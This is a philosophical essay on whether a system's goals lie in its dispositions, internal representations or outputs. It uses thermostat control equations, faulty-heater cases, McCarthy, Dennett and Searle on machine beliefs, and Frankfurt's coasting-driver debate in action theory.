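# Whether a system's goals lie in its dispositions or in its outputs

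## What it means to say that a system has a goal

People attribute goals to animals and machines as well as to each other. Biologists describe a falcon's flight as directed at catching prey, engineers build heat-seeking missiles, and a homeowner may say that the thermostat is trying to keep the living room warm. Philosophers disagree about what makes such statements true, if anything does. The candidates include what the system does, what it would do under other conditions, some state inside it, and the fact that attributing a goal to it helps an observer predict its behavior.

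Two electric heaters are in identical rooms, both at 20 degrees Celsius on a mild day. One is controlled by a working thermostat set to 20, and the other is unplugged. Both heaters are off, and someone who watched the rooms for an hour would see no difference between them. Many people would say that during that hour the heater with the thermostat has the goal of keeping its room at 20 degrees and the unplugged heater does not. If they are right, two systems can differ in their goals without differing, for the moment, in anything they do.

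### Terms

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. It defines an object's *output* as any change that the object produces in its surroundings. A heater's output is heat. The movement of a metal strip inside the thermostat is not output, because it happens within the system.

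A *disposition* is a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions. A thing can have a disposition even when those conditions are absent, as sugar is soluble while it sits dry in a bowl. A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would happen if things were different, such as "if someone dropped this sugar lump into tea, it would dissolve." Philosophers dispute whether dispositions explain counterfactuals or the reverse. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) takes seriously the view that the counterfactual is true because the thing has the disposition, and that the disposition is more than a list of true counterfactuals.

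The *goal state* is the condition that a system supposedly aims at or maintains, here a room at 20 degrees. Engineers use more exact terms, and Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* introduces them with a household furnace. The *setpoint*, or reference value, is the temperature on the dial. The *error* is the difference between the setpoint and the temperature that the sensor registers. A *disturbance* is an influence that would move the temperature away from the setpoint if nothing compensated for it, such as heat leaking through the walls or a draught from an open door. The thermostat lights the furnace when the room falls a little below the setpoint and shuts it down when the room rises a little above it.

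In *negative feedback*, an error causes an output that reduces the error. Feedback can also be positive, as in an amplifier that returns part of its output to its input with the same sign. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that positive feedback adds to the input without correcting anything.

### Four accounts

On the *output account*, a system's actual behaviour determines its goal. Having a goal is just reaching the same state repeatedly, perhaps from different starting points and despite interference. The two heaters' behaviour during the quiet hour does not distinguish them, but their earlier behaviour might, since the thermostat may have switched its heater on last night when the room cooled. If both heaters were first used this morning and nothing ever disturbs either room, the output account gives no reason to treat them differently.

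On the *dispositional account*, to have a goal is to be disposed to bring about or maintain a state across a range of circumstances. The thermostat heater has that disposition for the whole hour, even if the room never cools. Someone might object that the unplugged heater would also warm a cold room if somebody plugged it in. Defenders of the account therefore have to distinguish changes in a system's circumstances, like a draught, from changes to the system itself, like plugging it in.

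The *representational account* requires an internal state that stands for the goal and guides behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes one way this can work: the system compares an inner state representing the goal with its actual state, and alters the actual state. The representation need not be conscious. Whether the thermostat heater qualifies depends on whether its dial position represents a temperature or merely helps to cause one. The unplugged heater may also have its dial set to 20, but the dial does not guide that heater's behaviour.

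On the *interpretive account*, a system has a goal when treating it as a rational agent yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. The account applies to goals the standard that Dennett (1981) set for beliefs and desires in *True Believers*. Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. One can calculate from its physics, assume that it will work as designed, or adopt the intentional stance. This last strategy means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act on that. Dennett used the thermostat as a minimal case.

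Dennett saw that the standard might count everything as having goals. A lectern could be treated as an agent that wants above all to stay where it is, and its behavior would fit. He disqualified the lectern because everyone already knew it would do nothing, so the supposed desire adds no predictive power. Much the same is true of an unplugged heater. He also resisted the conclusion that goals exist only for the observer who finds them useful. People can choose whether to take up the intentional stance, but whether it then succeeds is an objective fact.

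### What makes a goal attribution true, and what shows that it is true

Suppose one room has a heater controlled by a thermostat and another has an unplugged heater. When both rooms get cold, only the first heater comes on. This is excellent evidence that the first heater had the goal of keeping its room at 20 degrees and the second didn't, but it doesn't mean that the goal consisted in the heater coming on. Similarly, litmus paper turning red is good evidence that a liquid is acidic, but the liquid was already acidic before the paper went in.

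Philosophers call whatever it is in the world that makes a statement true its truth-maker. Tugby, in *Teleology*, a short book on ends, goals and functions, demands that a theory of function specify truth-makers for true statements about functions, and one can demand the same of a theory of goals. The demand is easy to confuse with a request for a test. Okasha finds the confusion in a dispute between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved inner program guides it. Nagel's main objection was that nobody observes the program, so that people who judge a process to be goal-directed must be relying on something else, and from this he concluded that the definition should be a behavioural one. In Okasha's view the objection fails. People may well recognise goals by watching behaviour, and it could still be the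 case that a goal consists in something they do not see. (He rejects Mayr's theory for a different reason, which is that genes respond too much to their surroundings to serve as a stored set of instructions.)

The accounts differ on how closely the evidence for a goal is tied to what makes it true that the system has one. On the output account, the goal consists in what the heater does, so an observer who watches the heater is sampling the goal itself and can go wrong only by sampling too little. The interpretive account also ties the two closely, since Dennett held that one can confirm the existence of a belief only by assessing how well the predictive strategy works. On the dispositional and representational accounts, an observer can go wrong in more ways. A system might have a goal and never meet the occasion to show it, or it might behave as if it had the goal without having it, like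 a heater on a timer that happens to start just as the window opens. Tests on other evenings would add evidence that revealed the timer, but on the dispositional account the heater lacked the goal all along.

### Designers' purposes and biological functions

Asking what the makers intended does not tell the two heaters apart, because both may have been built on the same production line by people who wanted them to keep rooms warm.

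A working device can also do something other than what its designer intended. The Pearson chapter describes how one of its writers put new ovens against a kitchen wall that had the thermostat on its other side. When dinner bakes on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, the furnace stays off, and his study gets cold. The thermostat is controlling the temperature at one spot on the wall, although he wants it to keep the whole house warm.

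*Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 reply to a critic, makes the point, as Tugby reports it, that somebody may design a weapon that turns out, against all the designer's intentions, to have an organisation directed at killing innocent people. The designer's intention is therefore not sufficient to give the weapon its goal. Nor is an intention necessary, on the type of theory that Tugby is discussing, because a device with the right organisation could come about by accident and still be goal-directed. Tracing a missile's goal to an engineer's intention also doesn't help to explain goals in purely mechanical terms, because the intention is itself a goal-directed state.

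A *function* is also different from a goal. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Goals belong to activities and processes, or to the organisms that carry them out, whereas almost any trait can have a function. When a behaviour has both, they usually coincide. For example, attracting mates is both the goal and the function of a bird's courtship dance.

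In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright described a case in which a goal and a function seem to differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day. According to Wright, their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps, while the function of the movement is to keep up their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks that Wright got the biology partly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators. The distinction holds either way, since the plankton respond to light but natural selection favoured the response because of something that goes along with light.

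Some philosophers define function in terms of goals. Tugby gives the example of shivering, whose function on this view is to contribute to the body's goal of staying at 37 degrees. Similarly, the function of a thermostat's metal strip, which bends with the temperature, would be to contribute to the thermostat's goal. If this view is right, a theory of functions needs a theory of goals.

### From the 1943 paper to the present

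*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the word "teleology", for the study of ends and purposes, to a 1728 Latin treatise by the philosopher Christian Wolff. By the twentieth century, teleology had a bad reputation. Many scientists took it to imply that future events cause present ones, and behaviourist psychologists wanted to exclude purpose and intention from their science altogether.

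The 1943 paper came out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which would forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The predictor was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between a present state and an intended one.

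Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. They denied that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel produces random results, a clock's motion is useful and orderly but has no final condition, and a gun can just as well be fired at random. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This excluded a snake's strike at a frog because, although the snake needs a signal from the frog to aim, the strike is too fast for any further signal to correct it. The error that guides a torpedo is present when it corrects the torpedo's course, so this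 kind of teleology does not require the future to act on the past.

The same analysis covered people. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, tries to bring a glass of water to the mouth, the glass swings in wider and wider arcs until the water spills. The three writers compared this to a light-seeking machine that overshoots its target, corrects too hard and overshoots again.

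Their paper does not fit neatly under any one of the four accounts. Its official method was to study outputs and their relation to inputs while ignoring inner organisation, which suggests the output account. The phrase "may be interpreted", which they conceded was vague, points towards the interpretive account. Yet they also insisted that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, and negative feedback depends at least partly on how a machine works inside. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper on nearly every point. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, his central contention was that talk of purpose added nothing because ordinary causes already explained the behaviour.

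Other philosophers of science thought the idea could be made general. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Nagel in several works from 1961 onwards looked for an account that would cover both organisms and machines without mentioning minds. They relied mainly on plasticity (reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes) and persistence (compensating for interference).

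From the 1970s, attention moved to biological function. Okasha suggests this happened because cybernetics had lost its prominence, the existing definitions of goal-directedness had well-known defects, and biologists talk about functions every day but about goals much less often.

Interest in the topic has since returned in AI research and the philosophy of biology. The question is practical in AI research because no one directly sets a trained neural network's goal, so researchers have to judge from its behaviour or internal workings whether it has one. In the philosophy of biology, Okasha doubts that a tadpole's growth into a frog, the control of body temperature and the writing of an article have anything in common beyond a human readiness to see purpose in them. If they do share something, he argues, it must lie in the internal mechanism, and the most promising candidate is an inner representation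 of the goal state. Tugby starts from much the same failures of the mid-century theories, but finds it hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally contain representations. He instead explores the idea that goal-directedness is itself a disposition, a real property that a thing can have even while it is doing nothing.

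## A thermostat in a room already at the right temperature

Simple algebra shows why a heater with a thermostat does nothing on a mild day and what it would do on a cold one.

### How the loop works

Consider a heater that gives more heat the further the room falls below the setpoint. Let r be the setpoint, T the temperature of the room and k the amount of heat that the heater gives per degree of error. Then:

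output = k(r − T)

The temperature also depends on the output. Let d be the temperature that the room would have without heating, and let g be the number of degrees by which each unit of output warms the room. Then:

T = d + g × output

Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, gives a more general version of both equations, and calls the first the system equation and the second the environment equation. The temperature affects the output at the same time as the output affects the temperature, so one has to solve the equations together. The solution is the temperature at which the room settles and the output that keeps it there:

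T = (kgr + d) / (1 + kg)

output = k(r − d) / (1 + kg)

Suppose r = 20, k = 9 and g = 1. On a mild day, when the room would be at 20 degrees without heating, d = 20. The temperature is (180 + 20)/10 = 20 and the output is zero. On a cold day with d = 10, the temperature is (180 + 10)/10 = 19 and the output is 9. If d falls to 0, the room settles at 18 and the output is 18.

The same formula gives the heater's output on all of these days, without a separate rule for doing nothing. The output is zero when d equals r, so doing nothing is a special case of control.

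In this kind of loop, the room is at exactly 20 degrees only when the heater is doing nothing. Whenever there is work to do, some error has to remain, since without an error there would be no output. A larger k makes the error smaller. With k = 99, for example, the room would settle at 19.9 on the cold day. (There is a limit to this, because Marken notes that a system with a stronger response to error must also respond more slowly if it is to control properly.)

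This is awkward for the output account. If the goal is whatever temperature the room settles at, then the heater's goal was 19 degrees on the cold day and 18 on the freezing one. To find the 20-degree setting, an observer has to compare several days and work out the room temperature at which the heater's output would fall to zero. A defender can say that the goal depends on the whole record of behaviour, but then the record has to include some cold days.

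The heat output alone is even less informative. A heater set to 20 gives 9 units when d is 10, and a heater set to 15 also gives 9 units when d is 5. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, says that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. Cruise control keeps a car's speed steady, so one can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel the car will burn, because the fuel supply has to vary with the hills and the wind. Engineers call the quantity that the system keeps steady, such as the car's speed or the room's temperature, the *controlled variable*.

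The equations also allow negative output, which means cooling. If d were 25, the formula would give an output of −4.5. A heater can't cool, so its output would be zero, as it was on the mild day. But the room would stay at 25, and the heater couldn't correct the five-degree error.

An ordinary household thermostat switches the heat on and off rather than adjusting it smoothly. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and leaves it as it was in between. If the setting is 20, the temperature on a cold day goes up and down between 19 and 21. If the room would be at 10 degrees without heating and at 30 with the heater running non-stop, the heater runs half the time. When the room passes 20 degrees, the heater is on if the room is warming and off if it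 is cooling, so zero error no longer means zero output. The heater is also routinely off in winter, and it would be odd to say that the thermostat loses its goal each time the heater goes off and gets it back a few minutes later.

A thermostat keeps sensing the temperature and comparing it with the setpoint while the heater is off. In Marken's model, this comparison is continuous. As a room drifts from 20.5 degrees to 19.5, the metal strip in a simple thermostat bends without yet closing the switch. This bending is activity but not output, so a system can be active without taking overt action.

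This inner activity probably can't explain the difference between the thermostat heater and the unplugged one without appeal to dispositions. If the room stays at exactly 20 degrees, the strip doesn't move. Its position still depends on the temperature, but this only means that it would bend if the temperature changed. The strip in the unplugged heater may bend just as well.

### Whether the goal belongs to the controller or the whole system

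The *controller* is the part of the system that senses the temperature, compares it with the setpoint and calls for heat. Unplugging the heater sets g to zero. Suppose the controller still works because it is purely mechanical or has its own battery. On the mild day, the room is at 20 and the controller calls for no heat. On the cold day, the room is at 10 and the controller calls for 90 units of heat, but none arrives.

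Two other faults are worth comparing with this one. In the first, the sensor is dead and always gives a reading of 20. In the second, everything works but the heater can give at most 5 units of heat. On the mild day all of these heaters are silent in rooms at 20 degrees, exactly like the working one. They differ on the cold day:

| Heater | Heat called for | Heat delivered | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
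| Working | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Unplugged | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Dead sensor | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Too weak | 45 | 5 | 15 |

When the heater is unplugged, its controller is still disposed to call for heat if the room is cold, but the whole system, including the heating element and the power supply, is no longer disposed to keep the room at 20 degrees. Either the controller or the whole system could be the thing that has the goal. People who deny that the unplugged heater has the goal are presumably thinking of the whole system. Someone repairing it might well think of the controller and say that it is trying to turn on the heat.

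McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, discusses a similar case in which someone has cut the wires between a thermostat and its furnace. He would like to say that the thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold, because this way of talking could help someone fix it. He had a practical reason for caring about such distinctions. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the hot water. Neither was mistaken. A controller was trying to shut off the water, but the valve was stuck.

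Control theorists disagree about where a control system ends. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* lists a sensor, a comparator and an effector as the essential components. The effector acts on the surroundings. When a person controls a car's speed, it is the muscles of the right leg. Marken instead treats an organism's muscles as part of the environment and draws the boundary around the nervous system. By analogy, a heating element would be inside the system on the first scheme and outside it on the second. The equations are the same either way, so they don't determine which object has the goal.

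A controller can't maintain a room's temperature by itself. Defenders of the dispositional account can therefore say that the disconnected controller has a goal only if they accept a weaker disposition, such as one to send a heating signal when the room is cold. The goal is easier to locate in the controller on the representational account, provided that the dial setting counts as a representation.

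It is harder to attribute the goal to the controller when its sensor is dead. On the cold day, an observer outside the room could not tell this heater from the unplugged one, because neither gives any heat. But with the sensor stuck at 20, the controller doesn't call for heat either. It is no longer disposed to respond to the cold, although its comparator would call for heat if it received a lower reading. One could keep finding smaller dispositions in smaller working parts, but at some point it stops being plausible to call them the goal of keeping the room warm. If the sensor had stuck at 15 instead, the controller would call for 45 units whatever the weather, and on the cold day a powerful enough heater would bring the room to 55 degrees.

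If an electronic thermostat draws its power from the same socket as the heater, pulling the plug stops it from comparing temperatures, so the controller is disabled too. The dispositional account then gives no reason to ascribe a goal to either the controller or the whole system, since restoring power would change the system itself.

The weak heater seems to have the goal, even though it fails to reach it. It keeps the room above 19 degrees as long as d is at least about 14.5. Below that, it runs at full power and the room gets colder anyway. Every heater is too weak in cold enough weather, so the dispositional account can't require success in all conditions. It can require either success across some range of conditions or a disposition to act in the direction that reduces the error. The second option seems better for the cold day, since this heater would reduce its output if the room came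 close enough to 20.

### Whether a thermostat believes that the room is warm enough

McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats. His on-off thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its one goal is for the room to be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the Battle of Waterloo or what its own beliefs are. On this view, a thermostat in a room at the right temperature is in a definite mental state, because it believes that the room is OK.

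McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. He was mainly interested in more complicated machines. Even someone who has a program's full code often can't observe its current state, or can't simulate it fast enough to predict what it will do. Ascribing beliefs and goals to the program may then be the best way to express what they know about it. For thermostats, he claimed only the modest benefit that the same beliefs and goal fit all of them, even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms.

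He proposed criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs and goals together. The beliefs should be consistent, they should come from observation or follow from earlier beliefs, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The set should also be as small as possible, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones.

Dennett gave more explicit rules for which beliefs and desires to ascribe to a system under the intentional stance. The beliefs should mostly be truths that are relevant to the system's interests and available to it through experience, and the desires should be for things it believes are good for it.

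The quiet hour causes a problem for the interpretive account. Anyone who knows that the room will stay at 20 degrees already knows that the heater will do nothing, as with Dennett's lectern. If the test covered only what happens during that hour, the heater would have no stronger claim to a goal than the lectern. But with the heater, the intentional stance also lets us predict that it will come on if someone opens a window. If nobody opens one, this prediction is about what would have happened. The interpretive account therefore needs much the same counterfactuals as the dispositional account to reach the usual verdict. It also requires that talking about goals be a good way to predict those counterfactuals.

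*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets out a stricter standard, the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and a single physiological explanation could not credibly cover all of these behaviours and no others. Saying that the animal wants food identifies something they share that a mechanistic explanation would miss. A simple thermostat does badly by this standard, because one mechanism explains every time it closes the switch. McCarthy's point about the class of all thermostats does better, since a metal strip and a microchip work differently.

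The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a related worry about people. If brilliant Martians could predict human behaviour from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat, would humans have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view? Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone notices it. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares, but they would not see the pattern unless they recognised that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

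Dennett still regarded the thermostat as barely a case of an intentional system. It has no concept of heat, and the same control mechanism could be attached to different parts to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined improving its connections to the world by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without internal changes, which makes it clearer that its states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett thought there was "no magic moment" in this progression at which a real representation of the world appears.

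McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a code. A long coded message almost never has two solutions, although a very short one might. A thermostat resembles a very short message because it does so little that several descriptions fit. Its goal could be to keep the room at 20 degrees, or just the air next to the sensor. Both descriptions usually lead to the same predictions.

The philosopher John Searle rejected this approach in 1980. In his view, the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument. But he also asked readers to consider what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs, which have content, can be true or false, and can be strong or weak, anxious or secure. If thermostats had them, he argued, minds would be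 everywhere, and a science of the mind could not explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver. He insisted that this difference must be in the systems themselves, not in how an observer sees them.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never meant that all machines have beliefs. He held that beliefs are worth ascribing to a system only when they best express what somebody knows about it. For example, a child can be told that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace, and can understand this without knowing how the device works. He also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with at most one member, but leaving 0 and 1 out of the number system would make it worse.

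This reply works better against the charge that minds would be everywhere than against the charge about observers. The child may need to talk about the thermostat's beliefs while the engineer does not, and it would be strange if the thermostat had beliefs for one of them and not the other. Dennett answers the charge about observers better with his point that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact. But he conceded that the difference between thermostats and people, though one of degree, is so great that understanding thermostats gives very little basis for understanding people. Neither reply would persuade someone who shares Searle's starting point.

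Searle's objection is about beliefs, however, and having a goal may require less. A thermostat can be disposed to keep a room at 20 degrees without being anxious or confident about anything, and it has that disposition regardless of who is watching. So one can agree with Searle that thermostats believe nothing and still hold, on the dispositional account, that they have goals.

### Stopping when the result is good enough

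Some biologists and philosophers treat stopping at the right point as a mark of goal-directed activity. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mistakes in action* that birds stop gathering sticks when the pile is fit to protect eggs, and beavers stop building when enough water has collected behind the dam. They cite the biologist C. H. Waddington's remark that most activities of living things tend to produce a characteristic end result, and they find two properties in this, directedness and termination. Accounts based on persistence and plasticity focus more on how a system keeps going.

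The article's main claim is that goal-directed activities can go well or badly. An action has to occur when, and only when, it is required, and it has to start and finish at the right moment. For example, blood should clot after an injury, but a clot that forms without one can block an artery. If this is right, doing nothing can be correct, and a heater that stays off in a warm room is performing as it should. The article is about living things, though, for which survival helps set the standard. For a thermostat, the standard would have to come from somewhere else, such as its setpoint or its owner's wishes.

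Hill and colleagues also argue that something other than reaching the goal often ends the activity. The goal of eating is to supply the body's tissues with nutrients, which commonly takes several hours. An animal that ate until the nutrients arrived would eat far too much, but signals such as stomach stretching end the meal much earlier. Hill and colleagues call such a signal a *marker*, a physical indication that is distinct from what it indicates but regularly accompanies it. The temperature at a thermostat's sensor is likewise a marker for the temperature of the room, which is why a candle near the sensor can make the thermostat respond as if the whole room were warm. An animal that has stopped eating has usually not yet reached the goal, so its inactivity shows only that the marker has reached the right level.

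Stopping at the right point is evidence that a system has a goal only if the stop depends on the result. A heater that runs out of fuel just as the room reaches 20 degrees doesn't meet this condition, because it would have stopped even if the room had still been cold. Hill and colleagues offer the birds and beavers as familiar examples, not experimental findings. They predict that female zebra finches correct the males' nest-building against an internal standard, but note that this still needs an experimental test. Their evidence about feeding is stronger, because physiologists have identified several of the signals that end a meal.

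They deliberately separate being goal-directed from having a goal. On their view, biologists can describe the first by studying when an activity starts, how well it goes and when it ends, but whether the animal also has a goal or an intention is a further question about what explains the activity. A supporter of the representational account could therefore accept everything they report about nests and meals and still deny that the animals have goals. There is also no evidence from stopping for a heater just installed in a room at 20 degrees, because it has never started. To find out whether it is off because the room is warm enough, someone would have to let the room get cold.

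## A driver coasting downhill without touching the controls

People, too, can have a goal while doing nothing about it. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he never steers, brakes or accelerates. Frankfurt held that the driver is still guiding the car, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and in a position to do so fairly effectively. In this respect he is like the silent thermostat. But a driver also contains many smaller control systems, such as the one that keeps him breathing, so we have to ask which of their goals are his.

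### The causal theory of action

Frankfurt was arguing against the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson had set out in 1963. On this theory, an action differs from a mere movement in what causes it. Someone flips a switch intentionally only if a suitable reason causes her to flip it. The reason might be her desire to light the room and her belief that flipping the switch will do so.

Di Nucci (2013) points out in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that Davidson offered this only as a necessary condition. Davidson knew that a sufficient condition would run into *deviant causal chains*, in which the right reason causes the right movement in the wrong way. His example was a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens.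 His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused it to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally.

Some causal theorists reply that an intention has to guide the movement according to a plan. Di Nucci doubts that this helps. In another standard example, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample her to death. If the theory requires the killing to follow the gunman's plan of hitting her in the chest, the bullet could still hit a bulletproof vest and kill her by knocking her onto a knife. Adding detail to the plan wouldn't solve the problem, because a more elaborate accident could still fit it. In Di Nucci's view, these cases puzzle people because the climber and the gunman lack control, so a theory of action should start from control.

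This diagnosis is open to dispute. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley holds that the climber has a little control over dropping his partner, because he would also have become nervous and let go in a range of similar circumstances. Kelley thinks that control comes in degrees, and that the climber has too little of it, and of the wrong kind, to have acted intentionally.

### Being ready to correct

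Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to focus, as the causal theory does, on what happened before an action. The theory also implies that actions and mere happenings do not differ in themselves. He proposed looking instead at how the agent is related to the movement while it is going on.

Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. If a gust of wind pushes the car to the left, the gust explains the swerve, but some independent mechanism has to explain the return. That mechanism may never operate if nothing goes wrong. The account is dispositional because it requires only that corrections would occur if the behaviour were in jeopardy, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues had required negative feedback to control the behaviour.

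However, not all purposive movement is action. For Frankfurt, an action is a purposive movement that the agent guides. When the light fades, a person's pupils dilate. He counted this as purposive but not as an action, because the mechanism that guides it is not the person. He did not limit agents to humans, since a spider can walk or have its legs moved by someone else. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, likewise warns that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to explain simpler kinds of action.

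In *Passive action and causalism*, Zhu (2004) applied Frankfurt's idea to emotional behaviour, such as cheering when one's team wins or suddenly getting up to pace the room. People do these things without first forming an intention, but they can monitor and change what they are doing. Di Nucci extended the account to intentional action by also requiring that the agent can reasonably be expected to know, or find out, what she is doing. Someone who returns a call from an unfamiliar number and reaches a friend who was given that number yesterday controls the dialling, but has not intentionally phoned his friend.

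Hendrickx, who criticizes all these views, also discusses versions by Helen Steward (2012) and Yair Levy (2013) in *Agentially Controlled Action*. For Steward, a dancer's movements are her own because she has a continuing power to stop, reverse or alter them. She need not consciously supervise every detail, as long as she could start to at any moment. Levy requires the capacity and the opportunity to stop or continue intentionally, which covers habits like brushing one's teeth.

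Steward and Levy were explaining action, and their versions are less useful for explaining goals. Frankfurt's mechanism would bring the behaviour back on course, so there must be some outcome it corrects towards. Their versions rely instead on a power to stop or continue, which isn't directed at either.

### Whether an intention sustains the coasting

In *Passive Action* (1997), Mele defends the causal theory. He imagines a student, Peter, whose prospective fraternity brothers put him on a sled while he is asleep and push him down a snowy hill. Peter wakes up almost at once but lies still so that they will think the prank has failed to wake him. He is ready to take control if there is a log in the way, but there isn't one, and he lets the sled continue.

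Mele agrees that people like Peter and Frankfurt's driver are acting, but he thinks that their mental states cause what they do. The driver can be satisfied with the car's motion only if he has some desire or intention about it. It is natural to say that he coasts because he intends to, and to read "because" causally. His intention can be a cause of the coasting without having started it, since causes can also sustain what is already happening. A golfer who decides in the middle of her backswing that she has the wrong club stops, so her intention was sustaining the swing until then. Suppose the driver decides to coast and becomes paralysed halfway down. His decision is a cause of the whole descent, but only the part before the paralysis is purposive, because his intention sustains the descent in the right way only during that part.

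Mele also offers two counterexamples to Frankfurt, in both of which the driver is coasting purposively. In one, the driver is in no position to intervene because a mind-reading demon would paralyse him if he decided to, though he never decides to. In the other, a reckless driver is not prepared to intervene because he has decided to keep coasting whatever happens.

A defender of dispositions can reply that the demon would block the driver's disposition but has not removed it. Cases like this cause trouble for any simple counterfactual definition of a disposition. Kelley similarly suggests asking what the agent would do without such an intervener. This reply is awkward for Frankfurt, who in 1969 used an idle intervener to argue that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. According to Di Nucci, that argument is incompatible with the guidance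 account.

The reckless driver is less of a problem than he seems. Frankfurt's condition concerns interventions that would keep the behaviour on course, and this driver's aim is to coast. If a passenger reached for the handbrake, he would presumably push the hand away. If he would do nothing either to protect the coasting or to end it, it is hard to see how coasting could be his goal. Mele might answer with his example of a reader who is gently rocking in her chair and would stop if the chair met an obstacle. In his view, she may still have been rocking purposively. But a goal can be worth very little effort to someone, and even this reader keeps pushing as friction slows the chair.

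Mele's theory has difficulty explaining what the driver's intention sustains, because gravity is moving the car. Mele considers a driver who would have let the car roll out of indifference even if he had not decided to coast. He argues that the decision is still a cause of the coasting, just as one person's dialling makes a phone ring even if somebody else would otherwise have dialled the same number at the same moment. But a signal travels from the dialler to the phone, and nothing similar travels from the driver's intention to the wheels. The intention might matter by keeping him from braking, but he would not have braked anyway.

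Di Nucci objects that the driver may have no intention to coast. Perhaps he intends only to get home, and coasting doesn't interfere with that. Mele has shown that one can attribute an intention to coast, but not that one has to. It is also not enough that the driver doesn't intend to avoid coasting, since the absence of an intention is not a mental state that could cause anything. Di Nucci also cites Carolina Sartorio's argument that a bystander who lets a child drown fails to jump in because he didn't form an intention to jump in, not because he intended to stay out. The driver's failure to brake may have the same kind of explanation.

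Even if Di Nucci is right, the intention to get home still determines what would count as going wrong. A driver on his way home will correct a missed turning that someone out for a pleasure drive would ignore. Mele suggests that a desire may be part of what makes such counterfactuals true, and Di Nucci can accept that an intention to get home would lead the driver to intervene. They disagree about whether an intention causes the coasting while all is well, but the driver can have the goal either way.

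### An indifferent passenger with a brake pedal

Suppose the car is a driving school's and has a second brake pedal on the passenger's side, so the passenger can stop it as effectively as the driver can. But he doesn't care where the car goes, and he would do nothing if the driver missed the turning for home. He is able to intervene but not disposed to, and he does not have the goal of getting the car home.

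In a chapter of *Contemporary Action Theory* (Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela, 1997), Lennart Nordenfelt discusses and then questions the standard analysis of ability, on which a person is able to do whatever he would do if he tried. The passenger is able to correct the car's course in this sense, but he is disposed to correct it only if he would try when the car went off course.

The disposition to try can also exist without the ability to succeed. A driver who doesn't know that his brakes and steering have failed will still press the pedal when he sees a bend. In Mele's view, this driver is not performing an action of coasting, because the car is merely carrying him along. That seems right, but he still wants to get home. He is much like a controller that signals an unplugged heater to turn on.

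Frankfurt's phrase "prepared to intervene" can blur this distinction. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter 2023), a student paper for a course taught by Mele, proposes that being prepared should mean only being able to intervene. The reckless driver then counts as prepared because he could still brake, and in Carter's version he does brake when he sees his family in the road. This reading may save Frankfurt's account of action from the counterexample, but it would be too weak as an account of goals, because the indifferent passenger is prepared in the same sense.

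### Breathing and physiotherapy

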